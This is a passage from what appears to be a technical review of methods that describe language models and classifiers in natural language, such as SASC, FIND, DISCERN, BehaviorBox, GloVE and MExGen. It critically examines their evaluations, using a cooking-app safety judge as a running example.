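Testing the candidates on new sentences raised the recovery rate in every setting, by 13 points in the first two and by 22 with noise. A method that used the functions' gradients to construct texts with high values recovered only 9% of the topics, so more access to the target doesn't guarantee a better description.

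The 88% is too optimistic for someone auditing an unfamiliar model, because the phrases in that setting came from the dataset that the keyphrase describes, and an auditor doesn't know in advance which texts are relevant. The 67% seems a fairer guide, but it comes from functions built around a single keyphrase, so it doesn't measure performance on targets whose behaviour has no short description.

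### A whole model or a part of one

The function *f* can be the probability that a language model gives to a particular word. SASC then treats the whole model as a black box, provided that the model's owner makes such probabilities available. Singh and colleagues mainly used SASC on parts of BERT, which requires access to the model's internals. They applied it to 1,500 "transformer factors", recurring patterns that an earlier study had extracted from BERT's internal activations. Another application, to models that predict how small regions of the brain respond to stories, doesn't involve a language model's answers.

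Singh and colleagues compared SASC's descriptions of BERT factors with 31 that people had already written by hand. SASC's scored higher in 61% of cases and averaged 1.6 standard deviations, compared with 1.0 for the human descriptions. They conclude that the two can be of similar quality.

I don't think the comparison supports much more than that, because SASC selects its description using the same score and the human annotators did not. Some human descriptions are also hard to turn into test sentences. One annotator called a factor a "repetitive structure detector", while SASC described it as "versions or translations". GPT-3 can easily write ten sentences about translations, but ten with the right kind of repetition may be harder. A low score can therefore result from poor test sentences as well as from a poor description.

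There is some separate evidence that the descriptions are informative. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the factors and examined the 25 most important ones. For sorting news headlines by subject, 96% of these had descriptions relevant to the task, such as "professional sports teams", but for recognising emotions in tweets, only 35% did.

### An explainer that runs its own experiments

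SASC collects its phrases before the language model gets involved, whereas *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) lets the language model choose the inputs itself. FIND is a benchmark of more than 2,000 hidden functions. Some do arithmetic, some manipulate strings of letters, and others respond to words associated with a concept or map one thing to another, such as a country to its capital. For the concepts and mappings, the hidden function is a language model, Vicuna-13B, following a secret instruction, so these tasks are close to one language model investigating another.

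In one example, GPT-4 had to identify a function that responds to road transport. It first tested "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree", "car" and "house", and only "car" got a high value, 0.98. Its second batch included "bicycle", which got 0.41, and "airplane", which got 0.001. GPT-4 then tried "bus" (0.98), "train" (0.13) and "boat" (almost zero), followed by more words, including "motorcycle", "helicopter" and "submarine". It concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles, which is nearly right.

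Schwettmann and colleagues compared this approach with giving GPT-4 a fixed set of example inputs, and with giving it the examples and then letting it experiment. These are GPT-4's success rates:

| Hidden function | What GPT-4 had to produce | Own experiments | Examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Working code | 33% | – | – |
| Strings | Working code | 23% | – | – |
| Strings | A description | 82% | – | – |
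| Concepts | A description | 56% | 89% | 89% |
| Mappings | A description | 78% | 74% | 92% |

The best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Weaker models did much worse, and Llama-2 often made up a function's output without running it. A current model would probably beat GPT-4's 2023 results. GPT-6 Astra's success with Liu and Yang's stroke models suggests this, although Astra had more help there.

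### Descriptions too vague to fail

GPT-4's results on string functions depend heavily on the test. In the code test, its code has to reproduce the hidden function's exact output on ten inputs. In the description test, another language model sees three input–output pairs, one from the hidden function and two from other functions, and picks the pair that best fits GPT-4's description. Random guessing would score 33% on this second test.

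Suppose the hidden function reverses a word and then changes every "a" to "b", so that "apple" becomes "elppb". GPT-4 describes it as "reverses the word", which wrongly predicts "elppa". But if the alternatives are "APPLE" and "appld", the evaluator will still choose "elppb", and the description passes. Schwettmann and colleagues acknowledge that their test is more lenient towards unspecific descriptions and minor inaccuracies. It is unclear how much of the 59-point difference between descriptions and code comes from this leniency, because exact code is also harder to write.

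A vague description can also be impossible to test. For a function whose hidden keyphrase was "ungrammatical", SASC returned "language". Every sentence is an example of language, so no sentence could serve as the unrelated text. "Blocks inappropriate requests" has a similar problem as a description of the cooking-app judge. Two people could disagree about which requests are inappropriate, and a defender of the description could call any blocked recipe inappropriate. A usable description lets someone who has never seen the target sort new texts into those that fit and those that don't. A developer can check this by having two people, or two language models, sort the same texts independently.

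Adding detail to a description isn't always a solution. "Blocks requests to behead trout on weekdays" is easy to test, but it may be true only because the judge blocks all requests about beheading fish. Near misses, such as messages about trout on Sundays, about salmon, and about slicing bread, can show where the pattern stops. SASC's unrelated sentences rarely show this because they are neutral text.

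### Describing a classifier's mistakes

*DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) describes groups of texts that a classifier often gets wrong, and checks whether each description is too broad or too narrow. A program groups texts by the similarity of their embeddings from a separate model, and keeps the groups where the classifier's error rate is above its overall rate. GPT-3.5 describes what the texts in a group have in common. A second language model, Mixtral, checks which texts inside and outside the group fit the description, and GPT-3.5 revises it. The checks and revisions repeat until the description fits more than 80% of the texts inside the group and fewer than 20% of those outside, or for at most five rounds.

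This requires only the classifier's labels and the correct ones. For a news article classifier, one description was about legal and regulatory issues in the internet and technology sectors. The final version added that news articles "debated" these issues. Menon and Srivastava consider that more precise, but I find it hard to think of an article that would fit one version and not the other.

A limit of 20% can also allow many unrelated texts. In a collection of 1,500 articles, a description of a group of 30 would pass if it fit 25 of them and just under 20% of the other 1,470. It would fit about 318 articles in total, of which fewer than 8% belong to the group.

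A more serious problem is that Mixtral checks whether texts belong to the group, not whether the classifier gets them wrong. The description may therefore fit the texts without explaining the errors. If users of the cooking app mostly ask about fish, a group of wrongly blocked messages may well fit the description "questions about fish", whether or not mentioning fish causes the errors. To find out, someone would have to replace the fish in the messages with potatoes and send them again.

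Some groups may have high error rates only by chance. One of the news classifiers was right 75.8% of the time. If it is no more likely than usual to make a mistake on the articles in a group of ten, there is still a 45% chance that it gets at least three wrong, which puts the group's error rate above average and qualifies the group for a description. A language model can nearly always find something that ten similar articles have in common, so it will describe these chance groups as readily as the real ones.

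Menon and Srivastava do test whether the descriptions are useful for improving the classifier. They had GPT-3.5 write 1,000 new training examples, either from the final description, from its first draft or from sample texts alone, and then retrained the classifier:

| | Before | Sample texts only | First draft | Final description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 75.8% | 80.7% | 81.0% | 83.4% |
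| Types of question | 58.5% | 78.0% | 79.0% | 79.2% |
| Sentiment of COVID tweets | 47.7% | 48.1% | 48.6% | 49.1% |

The final description scored highest each time, but outside the news task it beat sample texts by about one point. With GPT-4 as the explainer, its lead over the first draft shrank from 2.5 points to 0.4 on news articles, and the first draft did better on question types. The revision loop may help less when the explainer is a stronger model.

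In another experiment, Mixtral used the descriptions to find real, unlabelled texts for people to label and add to the training data. Choosing the texts on which the classifier was least confident mostly worked better than this, especially when few texts were added.

Menon and Srivastava also asked 24 people to decide whether new texts matched a problem group. Those who saw descriptions were right 79.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for those who saw sample texts. So people can learn what the groups contain from the descriptions. But the participants weren't asked to predict the classifier's errors, which someone relying on it would want to do.

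### Where one language model does better than another

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares language models that generate free text, where mistakes are harder to count than in a classifier's labels. It searches for kinds of text that one model predicts better than another, such as the word "were" in phrases like "if you were". The method needs the probability that each model gives to every word of a text supplied by the researcher. A chat window doesn't show these probabilities, so the method is black-box only in the broad sense that includes access to numerical scores.

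BehaviorBox represents each word as a list of 770 numbers. The first 768 are an embedding of the word in its context, computed by a separate model called Longformer, and the last two are the probabilities from the two models being compared. A sparse autoencoder then learns 3,000 recurring components and represents each word using about 50 of them. Tjuatja and Neubig scaled up the two probabilities to make up 70% of the list's total magnitude, because the other 768 numbers would otherwise outweigh them.

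The words with the highest values on a component, up to 50 of them, form a group. The researchers keep the group if the median difference between the models' probabilities is more than 0.1, or if the median difference between the logarithms of those probabilities is more than 1. A difference of 1 between the logarithms means that one probability is about 2.7 times the other. A word with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.30 exceeds the first threshold. A rare word with probabilities of 0.010 and 0.002 exceeds the second, although the probabilities differ by only 0.008.

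Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a label for each group, then read the label together with the examples and kept, replaced or rejected it. Tjuatja and Neubig corrected or discarded the labels that were still wrong. These steps check that a label suits the words in its group, but they don't test it on other text.

They applied the method to versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 on about 80 million words from books, websites, code and other sources. The larger models did better on archaic spellings and dialect. The chat version of Llama-7B predicted the text worse overall than the original version, yet it did better on 17 of the 26 groups that separated them. Comparing Llama and OLMo models of the same size produced the most groups even though their overall scores were nearly identical, which shows that an average can hide many small differences.

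These differences might be specific to the 80 million words, so Tjuatja and Neubig also had Llama-13B and OLMo-13B generate text freely. They chose eight strings from the labels, such as a tab or a comma, predicted which model would produce each one more often, and checked the predictions against 500 texts from each model. Six predictions were confirmed with statistical significance. Llama used more tabs, quotation marks and web addresses, and OLMo used more commas.

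This is good evidence that some of the patterns are properties of the models and not only of the sample. But the researchers tested only labels that name a specific string, because a program can count those. They didn't test labels that depend on context, like the one about "if you were", although such labels are the main reason for using sentences instead of word counts. A direct check would be to find new passages that fit such a label and see whether the same model still predicts them better.

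### Asking which features mattered

A simpler approach is to show a language model some inputs and outputs and ask which features drove the output. Kroeger reports in *Are Large Language Models Post Hoc Explainers?* that language models correctly named the most important feature 72.19% of the time, averaged over four datasets and two models.

In the fuller version, *In-Context Explainers*, the prompt contains 16 slightly altered copies of an input and the change in output that each one produced. The features have names like A and B, so GPT-4 can't use prior knowledge of income or credit. GPT-4 then ranks the most important features. The models being explained were logistic regressions, small neural networks and a one-layer text classifier, not large language models.

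GPT-4's rankings were about as faithful as LIME's when both methods had only 16 altered copies. With its normal number of copies, LIME identified the important features of the logistic regressions almost perfectly. For the text classifiers, the researchers removed the three words that each method ranked highest and measured how far the classifier's probability moved. In GPT-4's most favourable result, the probability moved 35% more than it did after removing random words. The figure for LIME was 30% with 16 copies and about 41% with its normal number.

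For tables, the researchers generated 10,000 altered copies of each input and chose ones on which the target was most confident. This requires the target's output for every copy, so the method doesn't save queries in this form, even though the prompt is small.

Another variant gives GPT-4 a few other inputs, each with its output and LIME's explanation, and asks it to explain a new one. Four such examples were enough for it to imitate LIME. But GPT-4 gets only one output for the new input, so it can't work out which features affected that output. It is probably repeating the typical ranking from the examples. That works for a logistic regression, which gives each feature the same weight on every input, but it could fail badly for a language model that relies on different words in different questions.

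In all these versions, GPT-4 returns a ranking without a chance to test and revise it. Geng, Liu and colleagues have since applied the approach to credit-risk models, studying language models both as translators and as explainers in their own right.

### Behaviour that no sampled text brings out

A description can cover only behaviour that appeared while someone was looking. If a pattern affects a share *p* of messages, the chance that *n* randomly chosen messages all miss it is

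$$(1-p)^n$$

Suppose the cooking-app judge behaves oddly on one message in 1,000. A sample of 500 messages has a 61% chance of containing no examples. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 messages, and even then the sample might contain only one or two examples, hardly enough to recognise a pattern.

An explainer that selects its own inputs can do better than random sampling, but only if it chooses the right ones. In FIND, the agents tended to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't help when the hidden concept is arachnids or *The New York Times*. GPT-4's success rate on concepts was 56% without examples and 89% when it first saw ten example words, two of them related to the concept. It could usually describe the concept once it had seen a relevant word, and its main difficulty was finding one. Unlike an auditor, the people who chose the two related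 words already knew the concept.

Small exceptions are easy to miss for the same reason. One kind of FIND function returns the capital of any country except those in a certain region. An agent that tries France, Brazil and Kenya will see three correct capitals and may stop testing. Schwettmann and colleagues point out that such exceptions in a real model could come from bias in the training data.

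A search can also use the target's scores to find inputs that produce stronger responses. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) does this for image classifiers without using any existing images. A language model writes a description, an image generator draws it, and the classifier returns the probability of the class under study. Language models then revise the description according to whether the probability has risen or fallen. If the probability stays flat for three steps, they are instructed to try a completely different scene or subject.

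The same idea could work for text, as long as a partly right guess scores higher than a wrong one. If a judge responds to violence in general, a mildly violent message may raise the probability slightly and so guide the search. But if a judge blocks only messages that mention one particular brand of knife, every message without the brand name gets the same low score, and the search finds the rule only if it happens to try that name.

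## How can the decisions of a language-model judge be written out as rules?

One way is to collect a judge's verdicts, have a second language model name reasons for and against each one, and merge the reasons into a short list of if-then rules. GloVE, which Gajcin and colleagues at IBM introduced in October 2025, does this with black-box access. Its rules matched up to 98% of a judge's verdicts on standard test sets. But on at least one of those sets, the single rule "everything is harmful" would have done better than GloVE. GloVE doesn't test whether changing one of its reasons changes the verdict.

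### Why a written policy is not enough

A language-model judge is a language model that labels or grades texts. The term often refers to models that grade other models' answers, but *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses it for any model that applies a rubric or policy to a text, whoever wrote it. GloVE's judges label texts as harmful or harmless. Companies use such models as guardrails to check the messages a chatbot receives and sends. One is Meta's Llama Guard, which *ExpGuard* (2026) describes as a fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B that flags content according to a list of risk categories. IBM's equivalent is Granite Guardian.

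The developer of the cooking app needs the judge's general policy, because thousands of customers will send messages that nobody has tried yet.

Many guardrails come with a written policy. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), for instance, defines its categories of harm and adds a "controversial" label for content whose harmfulness depends on the context. Extracting rules from a guardrail's decisions is still useful because definitions don't settle which category a borderline message belongs to. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* cites an OpenAI rubric for political bias that relies on terms like "legitimate viewpoints", which different political traditions understand differently. Some judges have no written criteria, and *Auto-Rubric* (2025) links this to inconsistent verdicts.

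A judge may also fail to follow the policy it receives. *LPG* (2026) presents a guardrail that names the policy item a message violates, and reports that models reasoning freely tend to skim the policy and fall back on what they learned in training. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) found that the verdicts judges give when applying a whole set of rules at once are inconsistent with those they give when applying the same rules one by one. The written policy therefore describes how the developers wanted the judge to decide, and someone has to study its verdicts to learn how it actually does.

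### From one verdict to a sentence

GloVE starts from explanations of single verdicts, which come from its companion method, CLoVE. For the question about cutting the heads off fish, which the judge labelled harmful, CLoVE works as follows:

1. A separate language model proposes concepts that count towards "harmful" and concepts that count towards "harmless".
2. LIME sends the judge copies of the question with words missing and finds the words that influence the verdict most.
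3. A verifier drops every concept that those words don't support.
4. The remaining concepts form a sentence: harmful BECAUSE of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, DESPITE the culinary context and the genuine inquiry.

Suppose the first model had also proposed "threat against a person". None of the influential words ("cut off", "fish", "cooking") supports that, so the verifier would remove it. This filter is an advantage over LMExplainer, whose writer had to connect even "subway" to the chosen answer. The DESPITE half also shows the developer that the cooking context was present but did not change the judge's decision.

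The filter is only as reliable as LIME, however. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) mentions that LIME is documented to be unstable across repeated runs, so the filter could keep a concept in one run and drop it in the next. Replacing LIME with another method could also change the result. Agiollo (2024), in *From Large Language Models to Small Logic Programs*, compared local explanation methods on a range of text classification tasks and found that most were only loosely correlated with one another.

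CLoVE also needs many queries. Explaining 500 verdicts would take 2.5 million calls to the judge at 5,000 altered copies per text, the number Ribeiro and colleagues used in their timing test. That is feasible for a small guardrail model run on one's own hardware, but expensive for a large commercial model.

### From many sentences to a few rules

Hundreds of such sentences are no easier to read than hundreds of verdicts, so GloVE condenses them. It first builds a graph whose nodes are the concepts, grouped by the verdict they support. An arrow runs from each BECAUSE concept to each DESPITE concept in the same sentence.

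GloVE then repeatedly merges clusters of similar concepts that support the same verdict. For each cluster, a language model suggests several labels, and a program called FactReasoner estimates the probability that each label follows from each concept. GloVE chooses the label that follows from the most concepts. That label replaces those concepts in the graph and takes over their arrows, while the rest of the cluster stays unchanged. In Gajcin and colleagues' illustration, one cluster contains "term 'choke' used", "term 'smash' used" and "term 'shoot' used". The label "violent terminology" follows from all three, so GloVE chooses it over "mentions shooting".

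After the last round, GloVE reads the rules off the graph. A node with arrows becomes a rule of the form

$$\text{harmful IF } u \text{ DESPITE } v_1,\dots,v_L$$

which applies to a text that contains the concept *u* and at least one of the concepts *v*. A node without arrows becomes "harmful IF *u*".

The scoring favours broad labels because it does not penalise vagueness. "Potentially harmful content" follows from every concept in the example cluster, so it would get the maximum score, but the developer would learn nothing from the rule "harmful IF potentially harmful content".

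Rules can also conflict. If the judge blocked the fish question but allowed one about jointing a chicken, the graph could contain both "harmful IF cutting up bodies DESPITE cooking" and "harmless IF cooking DESPITE cutting up bodies". A new question about filleting a trout satisfies both rules. They correctly show that the judge has made both decisions, but the developer can't use them to predict its decision on the new question.

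Gajcin and colleagues prove two lemmas about the summary. The first guarantees that merging preserves every link. If "cutting off heads" had an arrow to "cooking" before merging, then whatever replaced the first has an arrow to whatever replaced the second. Merging can still create combinations that appeared in no verdict in the sample. For example, merging "cutting off heads" (despite cooking) with "shooting" (despite a video game) into "violence" produces a rule that also covers shooting in a cooking context.

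The second lemma sets a minimum probability that a final concept is present, based on the probabilities of the original concepts. The minimum shrinks with each round of merging. If FactReasoner's threshold is 0.9, the minimum is 90% of the original figure after one round and 35% after ten. The lemma also adds up the probabilities of the original concepts, which is valid only if no two of them occur in the same text. Concepts like "violent terminology" and "mentions shooting" often occur together.

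Both lemmas compare the final rules with the first set of sentences, so neither guarantees anything about the judge. If CLoVE gave the wrong reason for a verdict, merging would carry that reason into the rules.

### Comparing the rules with the verdicts

Gajcin and colleagues tested GloVE on seven datasets of harmful and harmless texts, using a version of Granite Guardian with 5 billion parameters and a version of Llama Guard with 8 billion. The baseline was GELPE, the method from Agiollo's paper, which finds important words in individual texts and fits a decision tree to them. The table gives fidelity, as the percentage of the judge's verdicts that the rules reproduced:

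| Dataset | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | Llama Guard: GloVE | Llama Guard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 88 | 61 | 93 | 97 |
| BeaverTails | 71 | 71 | 73 | 73 |
| HarmBench | 98 | 34 | 97 | 99 |
| OpenAIMod | 83 | 71 | 57 | 68 |
| SafeRLHF | 84 | 56 | 70 | 61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95 | 22 | 97 | 99 |
| XSTest | 74 | 52 | 60 | 63 |

For Granite Guardian, GloVE matches or beats GELPE on all seven. For Llama Guard, GELPE leads on five and GloVE on one, though several of GELPE's leads are too small to be meaningful. When Gajcin and colleagues reran GloVE for another experiment, its fidelity to Granite Guardian fell from 98% to 93% on HarmBench and from 83% to 74% on OpenAIMod.

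The highest scores come from datasets made up mostly or entirely of harmful requests. A working judge should label nearly all of those harmful, so a constant "harmful" should reproduce nearly all of its verdicts. Gajcin and colleagues don't include that comparison in their results table, but their other scores make it possible to estimate. One of these is F1, which ignores the texts that both the judge and the rules call harmless. If *H* is the share of texts that both call harmful and *E* is the share on which they disagree, then

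$$F_1=\frac{2H}{2H+E}$$

SimpleSafetyTests contains only harmful requests. GELPE's rules disagreed with Granite Guardian on 78% of them and were 78 percentage points less accurate, so the judge must have correctly answered "harmful" in practically every disagreement. GELPE's F1 of 0.35 means that its rules labelled about 21% of the requests harmful. Together, these figures mean that Granite Guardian labelled at least 97% of the requests harmful, even after allowing for rounding. A rule that always answered "harmful" would therefore have agreed with the judge more often than GloVE's rules (95%) and far more often than GELPE's (22%), so GloVE's lead on this dataset is over a baseline that had failed.

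XSTest is a fairer test. According to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), it has 450 prompts, some unsafe and some that only look unsafe. GloVE's F1 for Llama Guard was 0.66 and GELPE's was 0.08. Assuming that Gajcin and colleagues scored both methods on the same prompts, the same formula gives roughly this picture for every 100 prompts:

| | Blocked prompts predicted | Allowed prompts predicted | Total |
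|---|---|---|---|
| GloVE | 39 of 39 | 21 of 61 | 60 |
| GELPE | 2 of 39 | 61 of 61 | 63 |
| "Always harmless" | 0 of 39 | 61 of 61 | 61 |

GELPE's rules amount to little more than "always harmless". GloVE's rules match slightly fewer verdicts overall but are more informative. When the match rates for blocked and allowed prompts are averaged, GloVE scores about 67% and GELPE little more than 50%. However, GloVE wrongly predicts a block for about two-thirds of the prompts that Llama Guard allowed, so a developer would think the judge is much stricter than it is. In Gajcin and colleagues' small user study, people predicted verdicts on XSTest about equally well with either set of rules.

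These reconstructions are approximate because some of the published figures conflict. For Granite Guardian on HarmBench, for example, GloVE's reported fidelity is 98% and its reported F1 is 1.00, but F1 can't exceed 0.99 if the rules are wrong 2% of the time.

Gajcin and colleagues also ran GloVE without FactReasoner. Fidelity to Granite Guardian fell from 88% to 5% on AgentHarm and from 99% to 0% on SimpleSafetyTests. They write that it fell on every dataset for this judge, but their table shows a rise from 93% to 100% on HarmBench. Swings this large are easy to produce when the judge labels nearly every example in a dataset harmful, because changing a rule set's default answer from "harmful" to "harmless" can take its fidelity from nearly 100% to nearly zero.

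Removing FactReasoner from GloVE raised fidelity to Llama Guard on OpenAIMod from 56% to 73%, but F1 fell from 0.60 to zero. An F1 of zero means the rules never correctly predicted "harmful", so every verdict they matched was "harmless". Always predicting "harmless" would therefore have matched at least 73% of the verdicts, 17 points more than the full version of GloVE did.

### Altered texts

To test robustness, Gajcin and colleagues took 100 texts from each of five datasets and altered them in seven ways. A language model added unrelated material at the start and end, expanded the text, or replaced words with synonyms. Simpler programs removed spaces, inserted punctuation, changed capitalization, or swapped words. They left out the other two datasets because the language model often refused to paraphrase the harmful material in them.

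Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 points on OpenAIMod when unrelated material surrounded the texts, whereas the largest drop for GloVE's rules on any dataset was 10 points. Gajcin and colleagues consider this stability an advantage of GloVE.

For an explanation, though, it is a fault. The rules are supposed to describe the judge, so if an alteration changes the judge's verdicts, it should change the rules' predictions too. Surrounding the OpenAIMod texts with unrelated material made the rules 4 points more accurate and Granite Guardian 29 points less accurate. If the two started out about equally accurate, as they were on the full dataset, they must have disagreed on about a third of the altered texts. Inserting punctuation made Granite Guardian 19 points more accurate on the same dataset. At least 19 of its 100 verdicts must have changed, but the accuracy of the rules moved by only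 2 points, so a developer could not learn from them that punctuation affects this judge.

### Are the concepts causes?

Gajcin and colleagues present the concepts that pass CLoVE's filter as verified causes of the verdict, which is only partly justified. LIME tests the words by deleting them, but for the step from words to concept, CLoVE only uses a language model to check whether the words support the concept. "Cut off" and "heads" would support "distressing imagery", "cruelty to animals" and "instructions for using a knife" equally well.

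A stronger test changes the concept and sends the new question to the judge:

- "How do I take the heads off some fish I am cooking?" keeps the act but loses the phrase "cut off".
- "How do I cut off the fins of some fish I am cooking?" keeps the phrase but loses the heads.
- "How do I cut off the tops of some carrots I am cooking?" keeps the phrase but loses the animal.

If the judge blocks the text about carrots and allows the first question, its decisions depend on the phrase, and both BECAUSE concepts in CLoVE's sentence are wrong. Matton and colleagues' method for self-explanations makes this kind of edit and would need far fewer queries per text than LIME.

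*Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) applies the same logic to the written policy. It studies language models that check documents against regulations, and tests whether the verdict changes when the governing rule is removed, replaced with one from another field, or rewritten to reverse its obligations. The document stays the same. If the verdict doesn't change, the model didn't need the rule to reach it, even if the verdict was correct. An auditor could use this test alongside GloVE for any judge that takes its policy as part of the prompt.

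### Newer judges and other methods

No published work from 2026 seems to repeat GloVE's test on newer guardrails, but researchers have looked for the criteria that other judges use. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) studied GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash as judges that pick the better of two responses. The study used 27,734 pairs of responses and needed only the texts and the verdicts.

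Wedgwood and colleagues used a separate model to turn each response into an embedding, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between paired embeddings. This gave them 32 features that distinguish responses. GPT-5.1 described each feature after seeing the five pairs where it was strongest, and GPT-5-mini tried to recognise the feature in 100 other pairs. Eighteen of the 32 descriptions passed a statistical test. One feature contrasts concrete, measurable advice with openness to uncertainty. All three judges tended to prefer the concrete responses, while people preferred those that were more open to uncertainty.

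The readable features left out much of what drives the verdicts. Wedgwood and colleagues measured prediction on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of the pairs. The 32 readable features scored between 0.61 and 0.66, depending on the judge. Features from a neural network trained on the verdicts scored between 0.81 and 0.84, but at most six of the network's 32 features had a description that passed. The descriptions are also only correlational, because Wedgwood and colleagues did not rewrite a response to be more concrete and ask the judge again.

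Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart use a method closer to GloVE's in *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*. A language model names concepts that distinguish chosen from rejected responses, and a regression model with readable weights relates those concepts to the preferences, both across subject areas and within each one. Using weights avoids conflicts between rules, because when one concept counts for a text and another against it, their weights add up to a single total.

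Researchers with access to a judge's weights can examine its activations as well as its verdicts. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) examined 64 open models and found that a judge's activations can contain the information needed to agree with people even when its verdict is wrong. It is still unknown whether the judge used that information.

*J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also reads activations and extracts rules from them. The classifiers it explains are small language models fine-tuned for tasks such as detecting spam, toxicity or sarcasm. It translates a classifier's activations into words from the model's vocabulary, selects the words that best separate the model's verdicts, and fits a rule to them. The words are only names for internal states. For example, "worse" and "amazing" were both active for one negative text that contained neither word.

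Gao and colleagues report the comparison missing from GloVE's results. Across six two-label tasks, always giving the most common label matched between 50.0% and 57.2% of the classifiers' verdicts on new texts, while rules with 16 internal variables matched 88.8% on average. On five of the tasks, they also fitted rules to the words in the text, which is close to what GELPE does. Those rules reached 74.6% with 32 words, compared with 91.6% for rules with 16 internal variables.

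Gao and colleagues also looked separately at 281 texts that the classifiers got wrong, the cases that matter to a developer with a blocked fish question. J-Miner's rules reproduced 66.2% of these mistakes, and the rules based on literal words reproduced 50.9%. When the researchers kept the same variables but refitted the weights to the correct labels instead of the classifiers' verdicts, J-Miner's rules still reproduced 63.7% of the mistakes.

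## What happens when word-importance scores are rewritten as sentences?

A sentence is easier to read than a list of word-importance scores, but the scores may misdescribe the target model, or the sentence may misdescribe the scores. The wording also affects how useful the explanation is. In a June 2026 comparison, quoting the highest-scoring sentence of a passage helped a reader predict a model's other answers far more than a fluent rewrite did. Some of that help probably came from the facts in the quotation rather than from anything it revealed about the model.

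### From scores to a sentence

In verbalised attribution, a method such as LIME first scores the parts of an input by querying the target model, and then a template or a language model puts the scores into words. *Beyond Ranking Accuracy* (2026) describes several earlier systems that work this way, including TalkToModel, which lets people ask about a model in conversation. The language model in such a system mainly restates the attribution method's results.

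Suppose the judge behind the cooking app gives the fish question a 0.90 probability of being harmful. The simplest attribution method, leave-one-out, removes one word or phrase at a time and records how far that probability falls. With invented numbers:

| Removed | Probability of "harmful" afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "cut off" | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| "heads" | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| "fish" | 0.94 | −0.04 |
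| "cooking" | 0.97 | −0.07 |

A template that reports the top two scores gives:

*The words that counted most towards "harmful" were "cut off" and "heads".*

A language model asked for something more natural might write:

*The judge saw a violent request because the question describes beheading an animal, although the cooking context made it slightly less alarming.*

The template dropped the numbers, so the developer can't tell that "cut off" counted more than twice as much as "heads". It also left out the two words that counted towards "harmless". The rewrite restored "cooking" but added violence and beheading, which the scores don't support. A judge that reacts to "cut off" in any context, even "cut off the tops of the carrots", could produce the same table.

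### Scores for a model that returns only text

Leave-one-out requires a numerical output, but a chat model returns only text. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses scalarizers, functions that turn an output text into a number, usually by comparing it with the original output. The paper's method, MExGen, explains summaries and answers that a model bases on a supplied text.

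In their illustration, the text is two sentences about Beyoncé, and the question is where she was born. The model first answers that she was born and raised in Houston. MExGen then removes parts of the second sentence:

| What remains of the second sentence | New answer | Scalarizer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not in the context | 0.01 |
| "Born and raised in Houston" | She was born and raised in Houston | 1.0 |
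| "Born in Houston" | She was born in Houston | 0.4 |

The second row shows that removing the clause about when she became famous had no effect. In the third row, removing "and raised" lowers the number to 0.4 because the method compares texts, even though the model still names the right city. A template could then report that the model relied on "raised", which is true of the answer's wording but misleading for someone who wants to know where the model found "Houston".

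Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared six scalarizers:

| Scalarizer | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Log Prob | How probable the target finds its original output, given the altered input |
| Sim | Similarity between embeddings of the old and new outputs |
| BERT | BERTScore between the two outputs |
| BART, SUMM | How probable a second language model finds the old output, given the new one |
| Log NLI | Whether the new output follows from the old one, according to a second model |

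Only Log Prob needs more than text from the target. For an original output *y* with ℓ tokens and an altered input *x*, it is

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p\big(y_t\mid y_{<t},x\big)$$

To limit the number of queries, MExGen works from large units of text down to small ones:

1. A program splits the text into sentences or paragraphs.
2. It removes one or a few units at a time, sends what remains to the target and applies the scalarizer to each output.
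3. It calculates a score for each unit.
4. It splits the highest-scoring units into phrases or words, leaves the others whole and repeats the process.

For the third step, users can choose leave-one-out or one of two alternatives. C-LIME fits a linear model as LIME does, but with only five or ten altered copies per unit, each missing a few units. L-SHAP is based on the Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding a unit over the orders in which the units could be added. L-SHAP needs fewer queries because it considers only nearby units.

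For a text of 20 sentences with 25 words each, scoring all 500 words at ten copies per unit would take 5,000 queries. Scoring the sentences first takes 200 queries. Splitting the top two into words leaves 50 words and 18 sentences, which take another 680, for a total of 880. The saving depends on the first pass finding the right sentences. If two sentences state the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, and leave-one-out will then give both a score near zero.

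Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the scores by removing the top-ranked parts of each text, up to 20% of it, and measuring how much the output changed. MExGen outperformed PartitionSHAP, an existing tool, on seven of eight model-dataset combinations. The largest gap was for Llama-3-8B-Instruct answering questions, where MExGen's L-SHAP variant scored 57.0 and PartitionSHAP scored 38.5. Simple leave-one-out came within 2.5 points of the best MExGen variant every time.

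Text-only access seems to change the scores. When a small model summarised news articles, the rankings from text-only scalarizers correlated at only 0.43 to 0.58 with those from Log Prob, whereas two of the text-only scalarizers, BERT and Sim, correlated at 0.91 with each other. Log Prob was also the most robust when the researchers tested with a different scalarizer, and they recommend it wherever probabilities are available.

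Of 88 machine-learning practitioners who compared highlighted texts, 57% thought the text-only version, BERT, explained the model's summary better, and 35% chose Log Prob. Monteiro Paes and colleagues infer that text-only access may sometimes involve no loss. The votes are weak evidence for this because, as the researchers acknowledge in their limitations, they measure how plausible the explanations seem.

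### Paying for the queries in advance

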